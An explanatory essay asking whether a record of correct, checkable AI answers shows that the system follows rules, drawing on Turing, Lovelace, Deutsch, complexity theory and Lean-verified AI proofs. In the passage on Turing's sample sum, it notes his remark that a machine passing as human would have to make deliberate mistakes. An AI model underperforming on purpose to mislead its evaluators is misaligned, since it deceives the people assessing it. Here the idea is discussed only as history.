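# Does the reliability of checkable AI outputs show that the process behind them is rule-based and predictable?

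## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

People often judge artificial intelligence by results they can check, such as whether a sum is right, whether a computer program passes its tests, or whether proof-checking software accepts a proof. When a system keeps passing, people may conclude that it works by rules and that anyone who knows those rules can predict its behaviour. Versions of this idea go back to the first designs for calculating machines. Whether it is sound depends partly on philosophy and the theory of computation, and partly on what researchers find when they look inside real systems and measure what they do.

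A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, makes a simple case. An observer gives one ten thousand pairs of five-digit numbers to add, compares each answer with a pocket calculator's, and finds no mistakes. The observer concludes that the model must be following the rules of addition, the ones children learn at school, and that it will therefore do nothing unexpected. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

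1. The system's outputs are reliable: over a stated range of tasks, nearly all of them are correct.
2. People can check those outputs without knowing how the system produced them.
3. So there is a standard of correctness that the outputs meet.
4. So the process that generates the outputs applies that standard.
5. So the process is rule-based.
6. So people can predict what the system will do.

Hardly anyone writes out all six steps. The chain is reconstructed from authors who each hold some part of it, several of whom would reject the rest.

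Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and step 3 adds little to them, since anyone who can mark a sum right or wrong already has a standard. Up to this point, the standard belongs to the observer with the calculator. Step 4 moves it inside the machine and step 5 turns it into a procedure, and together they form the inference from reliability to rules. Step 6 is a separate inference, from rules to predictability, and both inferences need testing. Step 6 seems safe for addition, because anyone who knows how to carry can work out the answer in advance, but most of what people want from AI is less like addition.

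We can also infer predictability directly from reliability, without assuming that the process follows rules. A system that was right ten thousand times will probably be right the next time, whatever goes on inside it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on similar reasoning before anyone knew how it worked. This reasoning can be sound as long as the next task resembles the earlier ones. How much it shows depends on what "predict" means.

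### Three senses of "rule-based"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "rule-based". In its loose sense, the word applies to every computer, but it sounds informative because it also has a stricter sense.

In the loosest sense, a process is rule-based if the program and its inputs fix every step. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing gave the example of a wheel that makes a third of a turn each second unless a lever stops it. Anyone who knows the wheel's position and the state of the lever can look up its next position in a small table. A digital computer is the same sort of machine with an enormous number of positions. Even if a machine has a random element, such as throwing dice, an observer cannot normally tell it from one that takes its choices from the digits of pi, which are fixed.

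This sense applies to any digital computer, whether or not anyone has checked its answers, so even ten thousand correct answers add no evidence that it applies. A computer can also fit this sense and still give wrong answers. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where a machine working as designed produces a false statement. A program that only types "0 = 1" makes errors of conclusion but no errors of functioning.

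A narrower sense requires that a person wrote the rules. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human clerk who works from a book of rules and may not deviate from it. To program a machine, one asks the clerk how they do the job and translates the answer into instructions. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Huawei researchers Mao and Hong (2025) describe conventional software similarly. An engineer designs it according to chosen rules to meet a specification, so people can predict its behaviour from those rules.

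In the strict sense, a system is rule-based if it carries out a procedure short and clear enough for a person to state, whether or not a person put it there. The argument needs this sense, and "rule-based" without a qualifier is best kept for it. School addition is a clear example. To add 34957 and 70764, a person starts at the right, where 7 and 4 make 11, and writes 1 and carries 1. In the next column, 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, so the person writes 2 and carries 1. Continuing this way through the remaining columns gives 105721.

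The numbers come from Turing, who used them in a sample question for a machine trying to pass as human. The sample answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is what a clerk would get by forgetting to carry into the hundreds column. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he noted that a machine built for this game would have to make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. An observer would be right to mark the answer wrong but mistaken to infer from it that the machine had no rule for adding.

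Behaviour can also fit a rule that plays no part in producing it. Turing made a related distinction about people, between rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, which a person can be conscious of and act on, and laws of behaviour, such as that people squeak when pinched, which only describe regularities. He thought some of his opponents had confused the two when they argued that people could not be machines because people have no complete set of rules of conduct. The observer with the calculator could be accused of the same confusion in the other direction, having found a regularity in the model's answers and taken it for a rule the model acts on.

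### Outcome, output and path

"Predictable" is just as ambiguous and can mean three things. Outcome prediction means foreseeing that an answer will be correct, or that a goal will be reached, without necessarily knowing what the answer will be. Output prediction means foreseeing which particular answer will appear. Path prediction means foreseeing the steps that lead to it.

For sums, there is almost no difference between outcome and output, because only one number is correct. Anyone who can add and trusts the model to be right knows what it will print. This is peculiar to arithmetic, but a list of names can be sorted by countless correct programs. A long record of success supports the forecast that the model's next program will sort the names, but not a forecast of which program it will write. Even for sums, knowing the output doesn't reveal the path to it. Two people can agree on every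 total while one works from the right-hand column and the other rounds both numbers and then corrects.

So the observer's choice of addition as the example makes the argument more persuasive. People already know a short rule for addition, each problem has only one right answer, and predicting that the AI will be right means predicting its exact answer. People can easily carry the confidence this creates over to tasks with none of these features.

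### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a short run of digits. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Given some text, the program combines the tokens with the weights through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. At the end it has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities. The usual formula is

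p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next. In Mao and Hong's notation, the output y is a sample from a distribution p(y|x), the probability of each possible reply given the input x. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated in the light of the ones before it.

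An invented example shows the effect of temperature. Suppose a model completing Turing's sum has already produced "105", and only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, the correct "721" and the incorrect "621". Suppose the correct one scores 4 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the wrong token about 1.8% of the time, so if all ten thousand sums were like this one, it would get about 180 wrong. At a temperature of 0.5 it errs about once in 3,000 tries, and at 2 about 12% of the time. If the program always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing at random, it never errs on this sum. The weights are the same in every case, so part of the reliability the observer measures depends on a setting that the operator can easily change.

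The weights come from training. A training program shows the model huge quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Further training rewards the kinds of answers developers want. Developers don't need to write an instruction to carry the 1 in addition at any stage.

The person who wrote an adding program by hand can point to the line that does the carrying, explain why it is there, and use it to work out what the program will do with two new numbers. People also wrote the code that multiplies a language model's weights and the code that trains it, but that code is much the same whether the model is adding numbers or composing a letter. The model is therefore rule-based in the loosest sense, if its random draws are counted as inputs, but it has no hand-written rules for addition. Ten thousand right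 answers don't show whether it follows a procedure that a person could state, and researchers who have looked inside networks that add have found methods quite unlike the one taught in school.

### Who holds which part

In the oldest part of the argument, reliability follows from rules. In the nineteenth century the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. The military engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote an account of it, which Ada Lovelace translated in 1843, adding long notes of her own. Their *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* begins by dividing mathematics into a mechanical part, subject to "precise and invariable laws", and a part that demands reasoning. In her notes Lovelace wrote that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it could follow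 analysis but had no power to anticipate new truths.

Lovelace wanted reliability for a practical reason. She cited a comparison of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had calculated for the Moon's motion. Fourteen of them differed even in sign from one calculation to another, and of the remainder only 101 agreed exactly. She put most errors in astronomical computation down to mistakes in working out the coefficients, which the engine would eliminate. Her confidence rested on knowing the instructions, and she was clear that this did not require knowing the answers. Nobody need ever have worked out a formula for the engine to solve it, so long as people know the series of operations. She set out such a series, operation by operation, for one of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in many formulas. Someone who studies her table can foresee the engine's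 entire path and will still have to do the arithmetic to learn the number. (Turing's reply to a later version of her remark, that machines often took him by surprise, exploits the same gap.)

None of this supports the observer's inference about the language model. Lovelace knew the rules and expected correct answers from them, whereas the observer is inferring rules from correct answers. Even if the school method always gives the right sum, other methods may give it too.

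Mao and Hong accept the link between rules and predictability but draw the opposite conclusion about AI. In their view, the rules of an AI model's behaviour are hidden or only weakly observable, so engineers cannot treat it like conventional software. They quote Konstantine Buhler, who said at a May 2025 AI summit held by the investment firm Sequoia that a traditional computer that stores the number 73 will still have it next month, while an AI might come back with 73, 37, 72 or nothing at all. Mao and Hong think this contrast is too crude, because giving the same result every time is only repeatability, and sound conventional software may well have a probabilistic design. They care about whether anyone has rules for the behaviour. A user can sometimes tell whether a particular answer is true, but on their account the researcher who built the model still has no rules that determine when its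 answers will be true or false.

Checking an AI's output is different from predicting it, but pessimism about prediction is least convincing for tasks where the observer can check the output. Mao and Hong argue that ordinary error statistics do not apply to AI because, for most real inputs, nobody can define the expected output in advance. But anyone can define the expected output of a sum, so one can count a model's addition mistakes and estimate how often it will make more without knowing its inner rules. On checkable tasks, then, past reliability can at least be used to forecast outcomes, despite their objection.

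The physicist David Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* comes closer to the inference from reliability to rules. He wrote that every present-day computer program has a fixed, testable criterion for a successful output. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think and create new explanations as people do, would have none. His example of an ordinary program is a chess engine. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and the engine has to find one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely, and Deutsch credits every improvement since 1948 to confining the search more and more narrowly to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it might choose not to, or abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. The engine can do none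 of this because its designers left out the capacity to consider such options, and leaving it out is what enables the engine to play chess at all.

This gives the observer something like step 4, since the standard of success does shape the program. It does not establish step 5 in the strict sense, because "Find a move that leads to checkmate" defines success without specifying how to find the move.

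Deutsch disagrees with the argument about predictability. He assumes that the program is deterministic but still grants that a general intelligence's choices, "like an AI's, will be hard to predict without running it". The difference, in his view, is that nobody could prove from a general intelligence's initial state what it will never think. This implies that such a proof may be possible for an ordinary program. For example, we can be sure that a chess engine will never write a sonnet, even if we can't predict any of its moves. Such a guarantee is useful, but it only limits what the outputs can be, and step 6 is a much stronger claim.

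The contrast fits language models less clearly. They are trained on a fixed, testable criterion, the probability they give to the token that came next, but a request for advice on fixing a broken lamp has no single correct reply. Deutsch has nonetheless kept to his view. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode from September 2025, he called language models very useful, guessed that they let him write perhaps twice as fast, and said that their direction of progress is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. Clifford Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists among the points of a talk by Deutsch the blunter claim that AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. Deutsch does not claim to have proved this. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that nothing about AGI can be proved without a theory of it, which leaves one side of his contrast without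 a definition.

In the conversation with Sana, Deutsch also called adding 357 to 753 "mindless", a game with a well-defined objective, whereas a gardener is still working out what the garden should be while digging it. The same person can do both, and someone could watch a neighbour add correctly all afternoon without learning what the neighbour was going to plant. Deutsch holds that a chess engine, a language model and a human brain have the same basic computing power and differ in the kind of program they run. If so, a perfect record at addition is evidence about how a program handles addition, and applying it to the rest of what the program does requires some further reason.

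In a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would count that as convincing evidence of general intelligence, yet he also maintains that nobody can test for general intelligence the way one tests software. He says people recognize each other as general intelligences by telling their stories, and that thinking is mostly a matter of choosing motivations. His claims about evidence and testing are compatible if the convincing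 evidence is the model's account of how it chose and solved the problem, rather than the theory it produced. Physicists could check the theory line by line and still not know what sort of process had produced it.

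## What does checking an answer reveal about how it was produced?

Checking an answer doesn't show how it was produced, whether the answer is a theory of quantum gravity, which would take physicists years to check, or a simple factorization. Suppose a system reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. One multiplication confirms it: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

A system that factors 8051 as 83 × 97 may have used trial division, dividing 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers until one divided it exactly. That takes 23 divisions, the last of them by 83. Or it may have started from the fact that 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². Since a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors must be 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. It could also have looked the answer up in a stored table, or guessed. An observer checks the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, which gives 8051 however the system found the factors.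 Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, so this check doesn't favour any of them.

Evidence other than the answers, such as timing, can distinguish between the explanations. Trial division of 8049, which is 3 × 2683, finds the 3 on its second attempt. A search for a difference of squares that tries 90², 91² and so on succeeds only on its 1,254th attempt, with 1343² − 1340². If a system took far longer to factor 8049 than 8051, that would be a clue to its method.

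The difficulty of the task also matters. A lucky guess could plausibly explain correct factors of 8051, but not of the product of two 300-digit primes. Trial division can't explain them either, since no computer could finish it for a number that large. But the system's builder could have chosen the two primes, multiplied them and stored them in the machine. So a passed check can eliminate some explanations if people know how hard the task is, but the system may still have produced the answer without a rule for factoring.

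### Checking and finding

Computer scientists have a general theory of problems like this, where checking looks easier than finding. Konstantin Kakaes describes its two best-known classes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time for a problem involving n objects grows no faster than n^k for some constant k. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. If n is 1,000, then n³ is a billion, while 2^n, the number of ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, has 302 digits. Factoring is in NP because a computer can quickly multiply the factors together to check them, and online encryption depends on the difficulty of finding those factors.

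Every problem in NP can be solved by listing all the possible solutions and checking each one. In that sense a rule always exists for a checkable task, but it is uselessly slow on large problems. If P equalled NP, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would also have a quick procedure for finding them. This would be the closest thing to a theorem supporting the inference from reliability to rules, because there would at least be a fast general method that a system solving hard, checkable problems quickly could be following.

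A theorem that a procedure exists for solving a problem would still not show that the system followed that procedure, because the theorem is about the problem and the system may solve it another way. The definitions used in such a theorem also cover problems of every size, but an observer sees only a finite number of answers, and a large enough lookup table could have supplied all of them.

Another difficulty comes from a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. A computer runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more of its time, checks whatever they print, and stops at the first correct solution. If P equals NP, this method already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, though the constants are too large for anyone to use it. It counts as rule-based even in the strict sense, because its instructions fit in one sentence.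 But a person running it would not know in advance which program would succeed, or why that program worked.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, and researchers generally think the two classes are different. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. It was 97% until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The refutation lowered his confidence to 95%, and a new result on a related problem, described below, raised it to 96%.

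P = NP, the claim that would come closest to supporting the argument, is probably false. If it is false, some tasks have answers that can be checked quickly but no quick method that works on every case. A system could still do well on many of those cases by exploiting features they happen to share or by trying repeatedly. It might even do so by following a clear rule. P ≠ NP would remove one reason to expect such a rule, but it would not be evidence against one.

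### When the reliability comes from the checker

A generator that is usually wrong can still have a perfect record if its answers are checked before they are printed. For example, a program could pick a whole number from 2 to 89 at random, divide 8051 by it, and print the result only if the division is exact. Only 83 works, so the program picks a wrong number 87 times out of 88 on average, but it never prints a wrong answer. After 500 picks, it has a 99.7% chance of having found the factors. Computer scientists call methods like this Las Vegas algorithms. Their answers are always right, but the time they take depends on chance.

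An observer who saw only what the program printed would measure its reliability at 100%, because the division test filters out wrong answers. If the random picks were replaced with those of a trained model, a table or a person with a hunch, correct answers might appear faster or slower, but the observer would see the same perfect record.

The arithmetic is less forgiving if the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, and that the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also accepts a wrong one with probability e. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

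p / (p + (1 − p)e)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one in a thousand wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 99.9% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right only once in a thousand attempts, about half are. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers, every accepted answer is correct, however often the generator is wrong. We therefore learn least about the generator from the reliability of its accepted answers when the verifier is perfect.

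Some of the best-known mathematical discoveries by AI came from this arrangement. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, FunSearch, and used it on the cap set problem. The problem concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. In dimension 8, each point has eight coordinates, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, points. The task is to find the largest possible cap set, a collection in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The 256 points made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set, but larger ones exist, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

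FunSearch starts with a scoring program that people wrote. A language model writes a short program for building a cap set, and the system runs it and scores the result. Programs that run fast enough without obvious errors go into a database. The system then gives the model earlier programs from the database to use in its next attempt. After many rounds, one program produced a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. This set is easy to check. For any two points, only one third point would complete a forbidden trio, so a checker can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is not in the set.

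FunSearch outputs a program that people can read. That program is a rule, in the strict sense, for constructing the 512-point cap set, but a language model wrote the program, and nobody can state a rule for how the model did so. Someone who traced the cap set back to the program would find a clear procedure, but would be wrong to conclude that a clear procedure also produced the program.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied the same cycle to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. In 2026 the checker was often Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, or core, tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. According to Anthropic, its Claude models wrote a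 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in August 2026, working largely on their own for eleven days. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean code they wrote was the single line stating the theorem.

That one line and the kernel determined what would count as success, but not how to reach it. Anthropic's staff could therefore be sure before the run began that any finished proof the kernel accepted would be correct, without knowing what it would contain. Developers also use automatic checks to train models, and then the check changes the model as well as filtering its outputs.

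### Proof without explanation

In all these cases the observer sees the answer, but cryptographers have shown that an answer can be checked without being seen. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier learns nothing else.

Suppose the prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to prove that this is possible without revealing the colouring. The prover shuffles the colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, then writes each country's colour on a card and seals each card in an envelope. The verifier picks a border at random, the prover opens the envelopes for the two countries that share it, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle each time. If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least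 one border must be wrong in every round, so a cheating prover has at most a 99% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing a thousand rounds is at most about one in 23,000, and the verifier can ask for more rounds to lower it further.

By the end, the verifier has seen a thousand pairs of different colours chosen at random. Anyone could write down such a list without knowing how to colour the map. The proof is called "zero knowledge" because the verifier could have produced a record just like the real one without help. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given secure encryption, every claim with a quickly checkable solution has such a proof.

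Such a proof hides only the colouring and anything the colouring would have revealed about how the prover found it. The verifier still knows the map and the rules of the exchange, and learns that a colouring exists and, in this version, that the prover has one. The guarantee covers only the exchange, so a verifier who had watched the prover working on the map the day before might know a great deal about the method. Still, the verifier can be as certain as they like of the claim while knowing nothing about the reasons for it. People who receive a factorization or a cap set from an AI start with more information, because they can study the answer itself.

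### The four-colour theorem and the opaque genius

A mathematical proof should be the opposite case, since it consists of reasons. Philosophers began to doubt this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1977. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced it to a question about 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines that represent maps) and had a computer check them all, which took more than a month. No person could follow the whole calculation, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

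The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental. On this view, belief in a theorem proved by computer rests on the premise that carefully written programs reliably print true claims, which is a fact about equipment, like the accuracy of a thermometer. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reject this view, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. They compare relying on a program to relying on memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers having already proved some smaller result and carries on without stopping to test their memory. The final theorem depends on the earlier reasoning, which memory has preserved, and not on a premise about anyone's brain.

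Duede and Davey think that Appel and Haken's program extended the two mathematicians' reasoning in the same way. It did what they would have done by hand, but faster and without tiring, and they could in principle say at any moment which map the computer was working on and what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent. They borrow two conditions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, that people know and understand the procedure and that they can see how the code carries it out. The program might still malfunction, and evidence of that would undermine the conclusion. Without such evidence, its users are entitled to rely on it.

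Trained neural networks fail both conditions, in their view. The training is clear, and students write training programs as exercises. But a trained network's weights are so numerous and interact in such complicated ways that people generally cannot work out what procedure turns inputs into outputs.

Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognize which graphs can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake on test cases, and it now classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable. The mathematician has strong grounds for believing the theorem, but only the kind that a good track record gives, because nobody knows what reasoning, if any, the network has done. Burge made the same point with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people may believe the next claim, but on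 this account they do not know it as they know a theorem. The observer with ten thousand correct sums is in much the same position with the next sum.

Duede and Davey's solution is to attach a transparent proof-checker to the opaque model. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker checks it as a careful person would. If the checker accepts the proof, people can know the theorem even though they cannot follow the model and the proof is too long for anyone to read. A follower of Tymoczko could reply that people are still trusting equipment, now the checker and the hardware it runs on. Duede and Davey's answer is the one they gave about memory, and how convincing it is depends on whether running a program one understands is more like remembering or more like reading a thermometer. But the dispute is about what kind of knowledge people have of the theorem, and neither side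 thinks that checking the theorem shows how the model works.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians carried out Duede and Davey's proposal on a huge scale in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where the zeta function can equal zero, and this controls how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth formula. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked on the problem with Claude, released a proof in Lean without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct and gives its length as 17 million lines.

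The certificate rests on four findings. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages all accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

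Some of this looks like Tymoczko's experimental mathematics, with many laboratories repeating the same measurement. The formal guarantee for the two checkers looks more like Duede and Davey's transparent program, and in practice the community wanted both the repetition and the guarantee.

Checking the proof was far faster than finding it. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the complete exported proof in just under 28 minutes. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof below a given length is a problem in NP, so one would expect this difference if finding proofs is harder than checking them.

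These checks could all succeed without anyone understanding the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million separate declarations and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This is a very complete account of the theorems' dependencies, but it doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof or which attempts they abandoned.

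A Lean check may not even support the explanation published with it. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but the kernel never checked the written argument that people would read to learn why the theorem is true. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written argument.

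### Two proofs of one theorem

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Valiant counted the additions and multiplications needed to evaluate a formula, rather than counting a computer's logical steps.

The proofs concern the permanent, a calculation on square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the permanent adds all the products, including those the determinant subtracts. Written out in full, either calculation involves over two billion billion products for a 20 × 20 table, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut,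 because the number of operations needed for an n × n table must eventually outgrow every fixed power of n.

According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved that computing an n × n permanent takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, and OpenAI proved that it takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). Since n^k = exp(k log n), these bounds equal n^(c(log n)^(1/3)) and n^(c(log n)^(1/4)), where c is an unspecified positive constant allowed by the Ω. Both exponents keep growing slowly as n grows, so both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. Anthropic's bound is stronger, but both are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes.

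Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks certify them well beyond what a journal would require. Aaronson also wrote, on a first reading, that the techniques look similar. Each proof shortens or compresses something in a difficult way, then finishes with diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. In the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) adds that the proofs were released about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps.

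Aaronson learned this by reading the papers, and could not have learned it from knowing only that the kernel had accepted both proofs. A proof therefore gives people more information than a pair of factors does, because they can study its steps and compare them with someone else's. But those steps make up the finished argument and may not show how the model found it. Two models might reach similar proofs because they search in similar ways, because they learned from the same literature, or because there are few ways to approach the problem.

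### The destination without the journey

The mathematician Terence Tao has compared getting a proof from an AI to reaching a destination by helicopter, without the journey. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) takes up the comparison. A slow search with dead ends teaches mathematicians about their tools and how different fields fit together. When a machine goes straight to the answer, Schliesser argues, mathematicians face a trade-off between truth and informativeness. Neville Morley, a reader of the post, objected that one can at least watch which way a helicopter flies, and that an alien teleporter would be a better comparison. Schliesser agreed this was a fair point.

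Schliesser connects this with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque in this sense when the people who rely on it cannot survey its steps in the time they have. Opacity is therefore a practical matter, which more time or better tools might reduce. Schliesser notes that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way. Checking a colleague's proof does not reveal how the colleague thought of it either. But we can usually ask colleagues how they reached a result, and they tend to publish arguments that other people can reuse.

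Schliesser also concludes that answers without surveyable steps are fragile. On this view, skilled people will have to check them, and machines built to do the checking will be opaque too. This looks too pessimistic for formal proofs, because a proof-checker applies fixed rules of logic that people can read, which is why Duede and Davey wanted one. Schliesser's worry fits better where no such checker exists, and even in Lean someone has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means.

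Tao's worry applies even when an answer has been checked perfectly. In a September post, Tao (2026) wrote that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further progress. The answer would have little direct use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their fluid simulations can and cannot do. Much of the value lay in what mathematicians would learn by working towards it. OpenAI announced its solution five days later. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) responded by asking whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison suits someone who cares only about the result, but mathematicians also hope to use the method on other problems.

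In November, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three announcements in decreasing order of how "digested" they were, meaning how well people had absorbed them. A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow, also checked in Lean, came first, and the Riemann proof came last. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had earlier said it was more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke.

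People have begun to recover some of what was missing. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, but it relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems, which the checkers also accepted. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The shorter version doesn't change the result on the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives readers a far better chance of finding the ideas behind it.

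A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

An AI system's logs may also preserve part of the process that produced an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean-checked result about the zeta function, which it called an "unintended byproduct" of an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the transcript of a Claude sub-agent that worked on the zeta function for three and a half hours that month. Another instance of Claude had given it an idea to develop. The idea did not work, and the sub-agent reached its result by a route that its instructions had not suggested. The transcript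 contains 54 messages and 53 tool uses, much more than most mathematicians keep of their own false starts, but it omits the text the model generated while thinking.

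## Does reliable performance show that a system follows rules?

Even a complete record of the Claude sub-agent's work would not show whether it was following rules. Philosophers were arguing about how to tell long before language models existed, mostly using people as examples. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined boys learning English at two Danish schools. One school teaches an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin, and the other a streamlined modern one. The two grammars count the same sentences as correct, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who were taught it.

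For Quine, a rule fits behavior when it correctly describes it, and guides behavior when it helps cause it. He added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit people who grew up speaking English, but neither guides them. An examiner could mark ten thousand of the boys' sentences, find them all correct, and still not know which school each boy attended.

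Dreyfus (1972) noted in *What Computers Can't Do* that the planets' motion satisfies differential equations, though the planets aren't solving them. Similarly, a cyclist stays upright by winding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't follow this rule consciously, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they follow it unconsciously. The rule describes what a successful rider achieves, but not what happens in the rider's brain.

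Astronomers can predict the planets anyway, so someone who cares only about prediction might accept a rule that fits, provided they had good reason to believe it would keep fitting. For the planets, that reason comes from a law that people have also tested on moons, comets and falling bodies. For a language model that adds, it would have to come from evidence other than the sums already checked.

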